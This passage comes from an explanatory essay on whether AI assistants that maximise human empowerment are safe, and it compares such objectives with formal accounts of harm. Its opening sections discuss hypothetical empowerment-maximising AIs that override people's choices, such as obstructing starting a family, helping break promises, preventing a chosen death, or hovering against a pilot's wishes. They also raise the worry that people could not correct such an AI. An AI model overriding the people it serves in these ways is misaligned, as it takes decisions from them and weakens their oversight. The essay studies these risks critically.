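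This would probably improve the assistant's advice, but it requires inferring what people want, which brings back the problems of ambiguous evidence and changing preferences that goal-agnostic objectives were supposed to avoid. Byrnes suspects that a good enough learned part would make the empowerment part unnecessary or even harmful, since an AI that wanted people to flourish would already make them more powerful whenever that helped.

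Having a child is a harder case because it greatly reduces people's options for years. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses it to illustrate what may be the main risk of maximising empowerment. Parents have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, for example, so an assistant that maximises empowerment might obstruct people who are trying to start a family, which nobody wants.

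Counting goals instead of bits doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a couple's list contains having a child and taking five different trips, and that they have a capability of 0.9 for each. Using Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 2, their individual power is

$$\log_2(6\times0.9^2)\approx2.28 \text{ bits}.$$

Once the child is born, that goal counts as fully achieved, but the capability for each trip drops to, say, 0.5. Their power is then

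$$\log_2(1+5\times0.5^2)\approx1.17 \text{ bits}.$$

The couple have what they wanted most, but they score more than one bit lower because the formula gives the child the same weight as one trip.

A defender could reply that the horizon is too short. As Cannell points out, children are usually their parents' allies and can help them live longer. An assistant could also count the child's own power. But these answers make the assistant's advice depend on whether having a child increases somebody's power, when it should depend on whether the couple want one. Cannell says that an AI that empowers only a narrow, fixed group of people might try to end reproduction, but he expects the problem to shrink if the AI aims to empower humanity in general.

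Promises raise a similar difficulty. Suppose someone has promised to drive a friend to hospital on Saturday morning. They would have more options that morning if they broke the promise, so an assistant that maximises their power has a reason to help them break it.

People who keep their word earn trust, which gives them more options later. This defence works when other people will find out and the person has plenty of time to benefit, but not for a promise to someone who has since died, if nobody else knows about it. In the example of the lift, counting the friend's power as well would help, since the friend needs the lift. Heitzig and Potham expect their objective, which covers everyone's power, to lead an AI to make commitments of its own. That would make the AI's behaviour easier to rely on, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to respect people who want to bind themselves.

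Effective empowerment is no better, because it is zero for someone who keeps every promise. The assistant would therefore gain nothing by protecting that person's ability to keep them.

People sometimes act in order to give up options. One commenter on Cannell's post mentions environmentalists who let others tie them to a tree. The same commenter points to the spacecraft-landing game of Du and colleagues, where an assistant that weighted empowerment too heavily overrode the pilot and hovered, since a craft near the ground has fewer places to go. Cannell replies that the game is too short to test his claim. He argues that if the craft could run out of fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would best preserve the pilot's options. This explains why an assistant that considers the long term would land the craft, but it doesn't address the protesters, who may gain no options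 later.

Another commenter imagines an AI that puts a person in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Channel capacity would be enormous, but the person could not aim at any particular outcome. A measure based on reaching goals would give the box a low score. It would not address the commenter's other examples, which suggest that people may want less power than they could have, such as people who want others to share in power or who would rather not be able to destroy the sun with a typing error.

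In the most extreme example, a commenter called JenniferRM asks what such an AI would do if she decided to die after centuries of a full life. Cannell agrees that an AI maximising one person's power would always oppose that choice. He doesn't count this against the proposal, because he thinks an AI with ideal values would also prevent suicide. In his view, suffering causes the wish to die, and nearly everyone would choose to end the suffering instead if they could. Another commenter objects that several countries permit euthanasia and that it is sometimes the moral choice.

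Cannell's answer depends on a judgement about what is good for people, which a goal-agnostic objective was meant to avoid. He also suggested to JenniferRM that once the AI had made people powerful enough, its wishes might no longer matter. She answered that if she had to overpower or bargain with the AI to get something she might validly want, the proposal had already failed, because people would still need a separate way to correct the AI. She applied the same reasoning to anyone who wants even slightly less power than the AI could give them. Cannell responded that nobody would need to negotiate, since such an AI would already want to give people more options, but this doesn't help someone who wants fewer options.

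## Assistants trained to empower people

An assistant can help someone without knowing their goals, for example by moving a box out of their way. Three studies between 2020 and 2025 trained assistants to increase people's influence within narrow tasks: crossing a grid, landing a simulated spacecraft, cooking in a video game and writing a short program. Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, is an author of all three, so they belong to one line of research and don't independently confirm each other.

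### Blocked paths and a difficult landing

Du and colleagues started in 2020 with a small grid in which a simulated person headed straight for a goal but couldn't move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant could move the blocks and see everything except the goal. One assistant maximised the person's empowerment, estimated from the distinct end states of 1,000 simulated paths. The other inferred the goal by keeping a probability for each candidate square and updating it after each of the person's moves. The person started either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre with a block on each side. An attempt failed if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

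| Assistant | Success, corner | Success, centre | Average steps, centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 100% | 1.9 |

The averages leave out failed attempts. When the assistant had a short, correct list of candidate goals, goal inference needed about half as many steps as empowerment. With a wrong or long list, the assistant sometimes moved a block onto the goal. The person then waited next to the block, the assistant learned nothing from this, and the two stayed stuck. Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment at that point would free the goal, and suggest combining the methods. A better model of the person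 might also have helped, since someone who stops beside a block probably wants what is under it. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against this simple form of goal inference than against goal inference in general, which AssistanceZero later made work on a far larger scale.

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. An AI copilot sees the player's last 20 inputs but not the flags, and it replaces an input when it expects another to do much better. Du and colleagues trained two copilots with a reward for landing at the right site. One of them also received a small bonus for the variance of the lander's simulated end positions, which they used as a proxy for empowerment. A conference reviewer of the paper objected that the landing reward already encourages the copilot to infer the goal from the player's inputs. The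 experiment therefore tests empowerment alongside goal inference rather than as a replacement for it.

With simulated players, the benefit of the bonus depended on the kind of mistake the player made. A player that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 30.7% of games with the bonus copilot, 8.5% with the other copilot and 11.6% alone. A player that repeated its previous action 85% of the time did about equally well with either copilot (37.3% with the bonus and 38.4% without).

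Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, after 25 practice games. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, a highly significant difference. The bonus copilot slowed and steadied the craft, although players lost some sideways control. On a seven-point scale, players rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the bonus helped people land than that it made them feel in control. The paper also doesn't give the same people's landing rate without any copilot.

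The size of the bonus was critical because too large a bonus made the copilot hover. Du and colleagues tried bonus weights from 0.00001 to 10 and chose 0.001 because it produced the most landings with simulated players. Choosing the weight this way required knowing that players wanted to land. The same reviewer suggested that a wheelchair trained on the variance measure might cross through traffic instead of at a pedestrian crossing, because the outcomes in traffic vary more.

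### More obstacles and a shared kitchen

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* used the grid again in 2024, with 2, 5, 7 and 10 obstacles. Its assistant maximised effective empowerment, estimated with the contrastive method. With two obstacles, it eventually did about as well as Du and colleagues' variance method but took longer to learn. On the harder grids it scored much higher, while the variance method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. A version that always took the most empowering next step did far worse than one that also counted later steps, with a discount factor of 0.9.

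The second test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A network trained to imitate human players took the human's role, and the assistant learned from image-like observations of the kitchen. The scores, averaged over repeated training runs, were:

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Variance method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
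| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The cramped room result looks the most impressive because both baselines did badly there. The new method scored more than twice as much as reward inference and almost 18 times as much as the variance method, but a random assistant also beat both easily, perhaps because moving at random eventually takes it out of the cook's way. Measured against the random assistant, the new method's gains are about 21%, 40% and 32%. These are still substantial, though the figure for the coordination ring comes from only five training runs.

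Reward inference did not clearly beat the random assistant in any of the three layouts. This suggests that this particular method failed to learn a useful reward, but it is little evidence of what a better method could do. The comparison also lacks an assistant trained on the game's actual score, which would show how much room for improvement was left.

In one episode in the coordination ring, the assistant waited for the simulated human to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another onion to the same pot. A second pot was nearly full, so filling that one might have produced a meal sooner. The assistant followed the human's lead because its objective rewards helping the human's own actions have an effect.

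No real people took part. The assistant also learned by trial and error alongside its partner, which is easy with a simulated cook but would frustrate a real one.

### Writing the predictable part of a program

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (October 2025) avoids this problem by training on existing text. It studies coding assistants that suggest how to continue a program as someone types it. These assistants often start well, then guess wrong about what the programmer wants and write a long block of code that the programmer has to fix. The paper proposes that the assistant suggest only the longest continuation that a language model can readily predict.

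The method, called Empower, prepares its training examples as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Go through the text after the cut, one word fragment at a time, and multiply together the probabilities that a language model gives to the fragments.
3. Stop before the product falls below a set limit.
4. Train the assistant to produce exactly this stretch of text, followed by a stop.

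For example, suppose a program is cut off after "for i in". The next fragments are "range", "(n)" and ":", with probabilities of 0.96, 0.93 and 0.99. The first word of the loop's body then has a probability of 0.2. The cumulative product is 0.88 after the colon and 0.18 after the next word. With a limit of 0.8, the assistant learns to stop at the colon and let the programmer decide what the loop does.

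*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* writes the limit as $2^{-\eta}$. η was 0.32 in the simulated experiments, a probability of 80%, and 4 in the study with real programmers, a probability of about 6%. The paper's plain-language summary for ICML 2026 describes the training text as what the model is confident every human would write, which fits the 80% limit much better than the 6% one.

### From influence to predictability

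The connection with empowerment goes through an upper bound and two approximations. Let $s$ be the program so far, $A$ the text the person types next and $S^+$ the program afterwards. The person's effective empowerment is

$$I(A;S^+\mid s)=H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid S^+,s)\;\le\;H(A\mid s)\;\approx\;-\log_2\hat p(a\mid s).$$

The inequality drops the second entropy, which can't be negative. The last expression replaces the person with a language model $\hat p$ and replaces the average over everything the person might type with the one text $a$ that appears in the training data.

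The two sides of the inequality are equal in this setting. The paper sets the discount factor to zero, so $S^+$ is the program immediately after the person types. That program contains whatever they typed, so it determines $A$, and $H(A\mid S^+,s)$ is zero. A person's influence therefore equals their unpredictability. Choosing among 16 equally likely names for a variable counts as 4 bits, while choosing between a correct method and a faulty one counts as 1 bit. As with the lamps and the treatment switch, the number of bits doesn't reflect how much the choice matters.

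Replacing the person with a language model is fairly harmless on average. An imperfect model of the person has higher average surprise than a perfect one, so its average surprise is still an upper bound on the entropy.

Estimating entropy from a single text is less reliable. If the next word is "range" 90% of the time and one particular alternative the other 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. But the estimate from a single example is 0.15 bits if the word is "range" and 3.32 bits if it is the alternative. A word can therefore look predictable in one example even though the person had a real choice.

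Even a perfect upper bound on the person's influence would support only part of the method. If the person can't have much influence over a stretch of text, the assistant takes little away by writing it. But a high bound doesn't show that the person will have much influence after the assistant stops, because their influence can still be low. The training procedure never measures what the person can bring about later.

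The assistant may also end a suggestion in the middle of routine code, where there is nothing to decide. Because the probabilities multiply, a run of twenty boilerplate fragments with a probability of 87% each reaches a limit of 6%, just as a single choice among sixteen equally likely options does.

The programmer could write the same programs without the assistant. A good suggestion mainly saves time by helping them reach the next decision sooner. This is valuable, but it is a smaller achievement than increasing what someone can do.

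### Simulated programmers

In the simulated tests, a larger language model played the programmer. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten fragments of its own, for at most 50 rounds per problem. The training texts were the same model's attempts to solve 4,138 programming questions, with incorrect attempts left in.

The paper compared Empower with untrained assistants, some with a cap on the length of their suggestions, and with assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of fragments. The table gives the percentage of 554 problems solved:

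| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | Qwen3, 8B | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | Qwen3, 14B | 17.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Qwen3, 8B | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Qwen3, 14B | 24.9 | 17.4 |

Empower came first in every combination, although its lead in the fifth row is within the margin of error. It also did best on a score that gives less credit for a correct program when the programmer had to read and write more text. How often the programmer accepted suggestions was a poor predictor of success. When Llama 3.3 played the programmer, it accepted suggestions from untrained assistants with a ten-fragment cap more often than those from Empower, but solved fewer problems with them.

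The 2025 abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained on fixed-length text. With Gemma as the programmer, the average improvement over the 20-fragment version is about 117%. Only the combination of Llama 3.3 and the smaller Llama model gives a result close to 192%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the 192% figure.

A more serious gap is that the experiments never test the simulated programmer without an assistant. The programmer models are larger than the assistants, so a weak assistant could easily make them perform worse. Empower may have raised their success rate partly by making the assistant interfere less.

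### Eighteen real programmers

The human study compared Empower with an untrained version of the same small Llama model whose suggestions were capped at 20 fragments. A pilot study had favoured these two. Each of the 18 participants received one of two short Python problems and worked on it for 25 minutes without help. They then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each assistant, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

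| Measure | Empower | Untrained, capped |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference was 14 people to 4. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.031, so the result is significant either way. Participants also rated Empower's suggestions as more relevant in 61% of cases, but chance could easily produce that result.

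The acceptance rate rose by 31% in relative terms, but participants still ignored or rejected about 92% of Empower's suggestions. Empower also made fewer suggestions, so each participant accepted only about 17, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. The assistants differed more in how much suggested code each participant had to look at, which was roughly 9,000 characters with Empower and 27,000 with the other assistant.

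People may therefore have preferred Empower simply because it made fewer and shorter suggestions. To tell whether its choice of stopping points also mattered, a study would need to compare it with another assistant that makes equally few and equally short suggestions but chooses where to stop in some other way. The paper also doesn't report whether participants solved more problems or finished sooner with Empower, as they should if it saves them time on boilerplate. All the problems were short programming puzzles, and the paper leaves other kinds of code to future work.

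### Influence that outlasts the task

Together, the three studies measured task success, preference and acceptance. Preference is the weakest evidence of empowerment among these, given the warning in *Who's in Charge?* about short-term satisfaction. None of the assistants could resist correction, mislead anyone or act outside its task, so the results are not evidence about safety. The studies also did not check what people could do afterwards without the assistant.

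Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, ran a test closer to this last question, though with a simulated student and ordinary models not trained to empower people. A language model acting as the teacher read a weaker model's reasoning on a problem, 50 characters at a time, and could step in once. The four teachers stepped in 90% of the time, on average after seeing only 18% of the reasoning. Two of them interrupted in at least 98% of the cases where the student would have reached the right answer alone.

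The help turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of interventions and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. But it didn't reliably help the student with new problems that required the same skill. In a comparison on brain teasers, 50 human teachers stepped in later and less often, and were more inclined to give hints than full solutions. The student had only the earlier exchange to read, so the experiment can't show how much a person would remember. Its design would still suit tests of an empowerment-trained assistant, since it measures success with help separately from success afterwards.

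By 2026, coding tools had also moved from suggesting the next line to carrying out whole tasks. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared two modes of GitHub Copilot, one that answers a programmer's questions and one that works as an agent. The agent cut average completion time by 61.7% but did not significantly improve the correctness of the code, and users shifted from active collaboration to passive supervision. Such an agent should stop and ask at the right points, but *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that no principled method exists for finding the points where users should decide. One candidate is to stop where the next step becomes hard to predict, but an agent would need to distinguish decisions that matter from those that are merely unpredictable.

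Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose monitoring users' power from records of their interactions. Their method compares how often people achieve what they were trying to do with how often they would achieve it by chance. If those rates are 90% and 25%, outcomes must carry at least 1.37 bits of information about the person's goals. If the success rate falls to 60%, that minimum drops to 0.40 bits, which could serve as a warning. The method requires knowing what people were trying to do, which acceptance records don't show. The measure also stays high when an agent does all the work and delivers what the user asked for, so it would not detect the shift to passive supervision that Appelt and Glauben observed.

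## Whether losing empowerment is the same as being harmed

Protecting people's empowerment would be a much stronger safety objective if harming someone always meant reducing their power. Heitzig and Potham treat harm roughly this way. When a person asks for a dangerous tool, the AI assistant they describe weighs the power the tool adds now against the power the person would lose in an accident. They expect the assistant to hand over the tool only if an injury is very unlikely, and to be even more careful with tools for hurting others. They offer this as a hypothesis, without formal analysis. Testing whether harm always reduces power requires a definition of harm that doesn't mention power.

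### Worse off than under a default action

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. Suppose an agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$, with outcome $y$. Let $\bar a$ be a default action chosen for comparison, and let $U$ measure how good the result is for the person. The harm is

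$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

The sum runs over the outcomes $y^*$ that the default action might have produced, weighted by their probability given what actually happened. The maximum sets cases where the default would have been worse to zero, so they can't cancel cases where it would have been better. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit.

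For example, suppose a disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, let the default be no treatment, and assume the allergy is unrelated to a patient's chance of surviving untreated.

| | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
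|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in average utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises average utility is therefore indifferent between them. A harm-averse agent maximises $U-\lambda h$, where U is utility, h is harm and λ sets how much extra weight harm gets, so it chooses treatment 1.

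Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and will get back $100 on average, with large swings either way. Her assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and refund the $80. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the stake by 20. One that penalises variance never takes the guaranteed $10, and if it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant takes the $10, because it isn't penalised for market swings that would have happened anyway.

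The medical example shows that harm is different from lost power. Patients must survive to achieve nearly any goal, and both treatments raise their chance of survival from 50% to 80%. A measure of power based on those probabilities rates the treatments equally, even though one of them kills a tenth of the patients who receive it, and those patients would have lived without it.

### Why a better score for outcomes doesn't solve this

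Richens and colleagues prove that giving the system different scores for outcomes can't fix the problem in general. Their Theorem 4 covers any objective that averages a fixed score for the circumstances, the action and the outcome. For every such objective, the effects of the actions could change so that the objective permits a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action would be at least as good for the person on average and cause less harm. Retraining the system after the change doesn't help. The theorem requires a default action and at least two others, none of which is better than another regardless of how things turn out.

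A designer could score a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, so that the system correctly prefers treatment 1. But in another population the roles might be swapped, so that treatment 1 triggers the allergy and treatment 2 merely fails in some patients. Both treatments still save 80%. Because the outcome statistics are unchanged, the system still chooses treatment 1, which now kills people who would have lived.

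An assistant that maximises someone's later empowerment can fail in the same way if each outcome has a fixed empowerment score. The theorem shows that a harmful change exists but doesn't show that it is likely. The remedy is also hard to apply, because calculating harm requires a causal model of what would have happened to each patient. When that model is unknown, Richens and colleagues can still give upper bounds on harm.

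The calculation can be worth the effort. It has been applied to a model of how patients respond to different doses of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data. In that model, lowering the dose slightly from the most effective level reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

### When something else would have happened anyway

Measuring harm by comparing an action with a default gives odd results when something else would have caused the same harm. In a philosopher's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so by a simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm.

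Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, avoid this by using a more elaborate definition of causation, which allows some facts to stay fixed while others change. Hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman, take away the heart attack, and he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death. On their account, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

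1. The outcome is worse for the person than a *default utility*, a level of wellbeing that serves as the standard.
2. The action, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

Richens and colleagues handle such cases by counting only some of the causal paths from an action to its outcome. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have done so, they leave out Alice's effect on Eve and find that Alice harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, since no rule determines which paths to count. Richens and colleagues reply that the freedom is necessary, because people can judge two cases differently even when the causal structure is the same. In their examples, people tend to see harm when a thief takes $1 from Bob and so prevents another thief from taking $2, but not when someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture.

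The two accounts also handle failing to help differently. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. This need not count as harm under either account. Richens and colleagues can make keeping the clubs the default action, and Beckers and colleagues can set the default utility at Robin's wellbeing without clubs. The default can also vary with custom. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where waiters don't expect one.

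The accounts give different results in a harder case from Richens and colleagues. Alice keeps her clubs, and a robber then attacks Bob, but would have left him alone if Bob had been holding a club. The robber clearly harmed Bob, so the default utility must be higher than Bob's wellbeing after the robbery. But then Alice also meets both conditions for harm, although she only failed to help. If keeping the clubs is the default action, she does no harm.

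Default actions have their own difficulty. Beckers and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They instead set the default utility at being cured and compare each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 2 then harms the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of patients die under it and treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them. Leaving everyone untreated would harm 46%. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline, and that anyone judging a doctor who ignored guidelines should use the recommended treatment as the baseline. They add that people usually want to know how a medicine compares with no medicine, which the 16% figure doesn't show.

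Under both accounts, whoever chooses the default makes the most contentious judgement. For an AI system, the formula from Richens and colleagues is easier to use, because checking every alternative and every set of fixed facts is infeasible in large models. The causal account is safer where several AI systems might each do the same damage. Under a simple comparison, none of them would count as having done harm, since another would have done the same damage anyway.

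### Reachable, but by whose choice?

Measures of side effects offer a possible bridge between harm and lost power, since they count what an action has put out of reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with how easily an agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

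where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the journey takes under policy π. If the agent's action has led to state $s_t$, and $s'_t$ is the state chosen for comparison, the penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s}\max\{R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\}.$$

A simpler penalty, based on whether the agent could still return to the comparison state, would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability grows with the damage. (Attainable utility preservation uses a similar sum over reward functions instead of states.)

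One difference from empowerment is that $R$ describes what the AI system can reach. Suppose an assistant takes someone's keys. The person may now be stuck, but the assistant can still reach every earlier arrangement because it could hand the keys back. If the measure ignores delay, the penalty is zero.

Calculating reachability for the person instead would help only partly. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, point out that a state can stay reachable entirely through the actions of others. If an assistant stops letting someone choose among four rooms and moves them to a random one every hour, they will still visit every room eventually, so reachability without discounting stays at 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the reachability of each room falls from 0.9 to 0.69 because it takes longer to get there. Empowerment over the next step falls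 from 2 bits to 0 because the person can no longer choose where they go.

Empowerment can also miss changes that relative reachability detects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that destroys a vase but leaves its own empowerment unchanged, because a different state has become reachable. Similarly, suppose an assistant bricks up someone's workshop and opens a pantry. The person can still choose from four rooms, so their empowerment is still 2 bits. If the five rooms are the only states and there is no discounting, relative reachability for the person gives a penalty of 1/5 for the lost workshop. Neither number measures whether the person minds, which depends on how much they wanted the workshop.

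### Harm without lost options

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman lists the harms as pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death. Disability, death and serious disease usually take options away, but pain and discomfort often don't. Suppose a dentist could give a patient an anaesthetic but drills without one. An hour later, the patient can do everything they could have done if the dentist had used it. If a painless visit is worth 1 and a painful one 0.6, the harm relative to using the anaesthetic is 0.4, while the loss of empowerment is zero at any horizon that reaches past the appointment.

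Severe pain reduces empowerment by making it harder to act, but mild pain prevents few actions, and its harm doesn't consist in preventing them. Measuring empowerment by the number of goals a person can achieve, instead of in bits, doesn't help much, since freedom from pain would be only one goal among many.

An insult is a clearer case of harm without a loss of empowerment. If an assistant privately humiliates someone who then carries on exactly as before, that person still has all the same options. The insult may lower their confidence or damage their reputation, which would reduce their power, but it hurts even if neither happens.

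Deception can leave people's influence intact while leading them to use it against their own interests. Suppose an assistant secretly switches the labels on four doors. As with the switch that does the opposite of its label, channel capacity doesn't change, but a person who wants the study now walks into the cellar and falls down the rotten stairs. Individual power can register this kind of misplaced trust, but it could still miss a deception that doesn't stop anyone from reaching a goal on the list, such as an assistant posing as an old friend. Under the formula from Richens and colleagues, such a deception's status as a harm depends on whether the person's utility includes the truth of their beliefs or only how they feel.

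### Lost options without harm

People can also lose options without being worse off. Suppose a man who wants to stop gambling asks his assistant to block betting sites for a year. He can now bring about fewer outcomes, but he expects to be better off, and on average he is. The formula may still assign some harm, because it counts any evening on which he would have won, but the amount depends on what he would have gained on those evenings, not on how many sites are blocked.

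Empowerment and harm are only loosely connected, as the example of a guard rail shows. A hiker on a ledge can walk to any of four spots or step off into a ravine. If the hiker never slips, the five possible outcomes give an empowerment of 2.32 bits, and a rail that makes falling impossible lowers it to 2 bits. If the hiker slips into the ravine one time in ten when walking to any of the spots, empowerment without the rail is about 1.92 bits, so the rail raises it to 2 bits. In both cases the hiker loses only the ability to fall, which they never wanted.

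Losing choices that don't matter to a person reduces their empowerment without harming them. If a hospital replaces a patient's panel of 20 lamps with a panel of 10, the patient loses 10 bits of empowerment but suffers no harm if they don't care about lamp patterns.

Death usually counts as both a harm and a loss of empowerment, because it takes away both wellbeing and options. Euthanasia for a patient in great pain may be an exception. Beckers and colleagues treat the dispute over it as a disagreement about the right default utility, so one can hold that the doctor did no harm even though the patient lost every option.

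### What a theorem would have to assume

No known theorem bounds harm by a multiple of lost empowerment. Any such theorem would need further conditions, because the dentist causes harm with no loss of empowerment. A bound in the other direction would need them too, because the rail on the sure-footed hiker's ledge reduces empowerment without causing harm.

A bound is easy to prove if we assume enough. Write $\mathfrak{E}(y)$ for the person's empowerment after outcome $y$, and suppose that for any two outcomes

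$$U(y^*)-U(y)\;\le\; c\,\max\{0,\;\mathfrak{E}(y^*)-\mathfrak{E}(y)\}.$$

Substituting this into the definition of harm and averaging gives

$$\text{expected harm}\;\le\; c\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\;\mathfrak{E}(Y_{\bar a})-\mathfrak{E}(Y_a)\}\right].$$

But the conclusion depends entirely on the premise, and accepting the premise means already believing that wellbeing consists in having options. The premise implies that two outcomes with the same empowerment are equally good, which rules out the dentist example, and that an outcome with more empowerment is never worse.

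A more believable premise is that utility has two parts, $U=c\,\mathfrak{E}+V$, where $V$ covers everything besides empowerment that matters to the person, such as pain, company and truth. Expected harm is then at most $c$ times the expected loss of empowerment, plus the harm to $V$. Protecting empowerment is therefore one part of preventing harm, but someone still has to specify $V$, so the objective is no longer goal-agnostic.

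The loss in both bounds also counts decreases in empowerment without offsetting them against gains. Suppose each tenant in a group has two open doors, and an assistant opens two more for half of them and locks one for the other half. Empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2 for the first half and falls from 1 bit to 0 for the second. The average is unchanged, but the expected loss is half a bit, which any measure that compares only averages would miss.

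Measuring power by goals has the same problem. Suppose someone cares only about one goal on the assistant's list, and the assistant never lowers their chance of reaching any goal on it. Their average utility can't fall, but they can still be harmed. A patient whose only goal is to survive has a better chance with treatment 2 than with no treatment, but the treatment may still kill them when they would have lived without it.

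### Compared with what?

Whether someone has lost empowerment, and whether they have been harmed, both depend on the comparison case, and changing it can turn a loss into a gain. Suppose a landlord is about to lock two of a tenant's four rooms. An assistant locks one room first, and the landlord gives up on locking any. Compared with before, the tenant has lost one room and 0.42 bits of empowerment. Compared with the assistant doing nothing, the tenant has gained one room and 0.58 bits. If the assistant could have kept all four rooms open by calling a lawyer, the tenant has lost one room compared with that option.

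The simplest choice is to compare the person's situation before and after. *Owner-Harm* (2026) does this for the person or company that deploys an AI agent. It counts the agent as harming its owner if the agent's actions help cause a change that leaves the owner worse off than at the start. By this standard, an agent harms its owner by selling falling shares at a £10 loss to avoid a £50 loss, but not by reducing a guaranteed £100 gain to £10.

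Comparing with inaction avoids these results but creates other problems. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI system driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the system isn't penalized for spilling coffee over the seats. Similarly, an assistant that manages all of someone's money could severely restrict their spending and still count as empowering them if nobody would otherwise pay the bills. Yang and colleagues avoid a fixed choice by measuring disempowerment against a *reference assistant*, which the designer has to specify.

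The comparison also depends on whose model of the world is used. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the expected harm of a decision within the AI's internal model, relative to a baseline decision that turned out harmless. An AI with a mistaken model could therefore expect no harm from an action that causes a lot of harm.

Even with an agreed default, people can disagree about which alternatives existed. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer had given the car only two options, hitting the fence or hitting the other car, and the second would have injured Bob more severely. The manufacturer can therefore argue that hitting the fence was justified. Bob says that the car should have alerted him and that he could have steered around the obstacle.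 If the model includes that third option and Bob is right about his driving, the car harmed him and the manufacturer's justification fails. The same problem arises with lost power. If designers give an assistant a model that omits the option of asking the person, taking a decision away from them may look like the best the assistant could have done.

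## Protecting the power of several people

An assistant that works for one person usually affects others. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews how this happens with assistants built on language models. Several people may share an assistant, it may deal with other people or their assistants for its user, or its sensors may pick up people nearby who never chose to use it.

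One person's actions are often noise in another's channel. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, build a measure on this idea. In the simplest case, when someone controls a single quantity, their empowerment is

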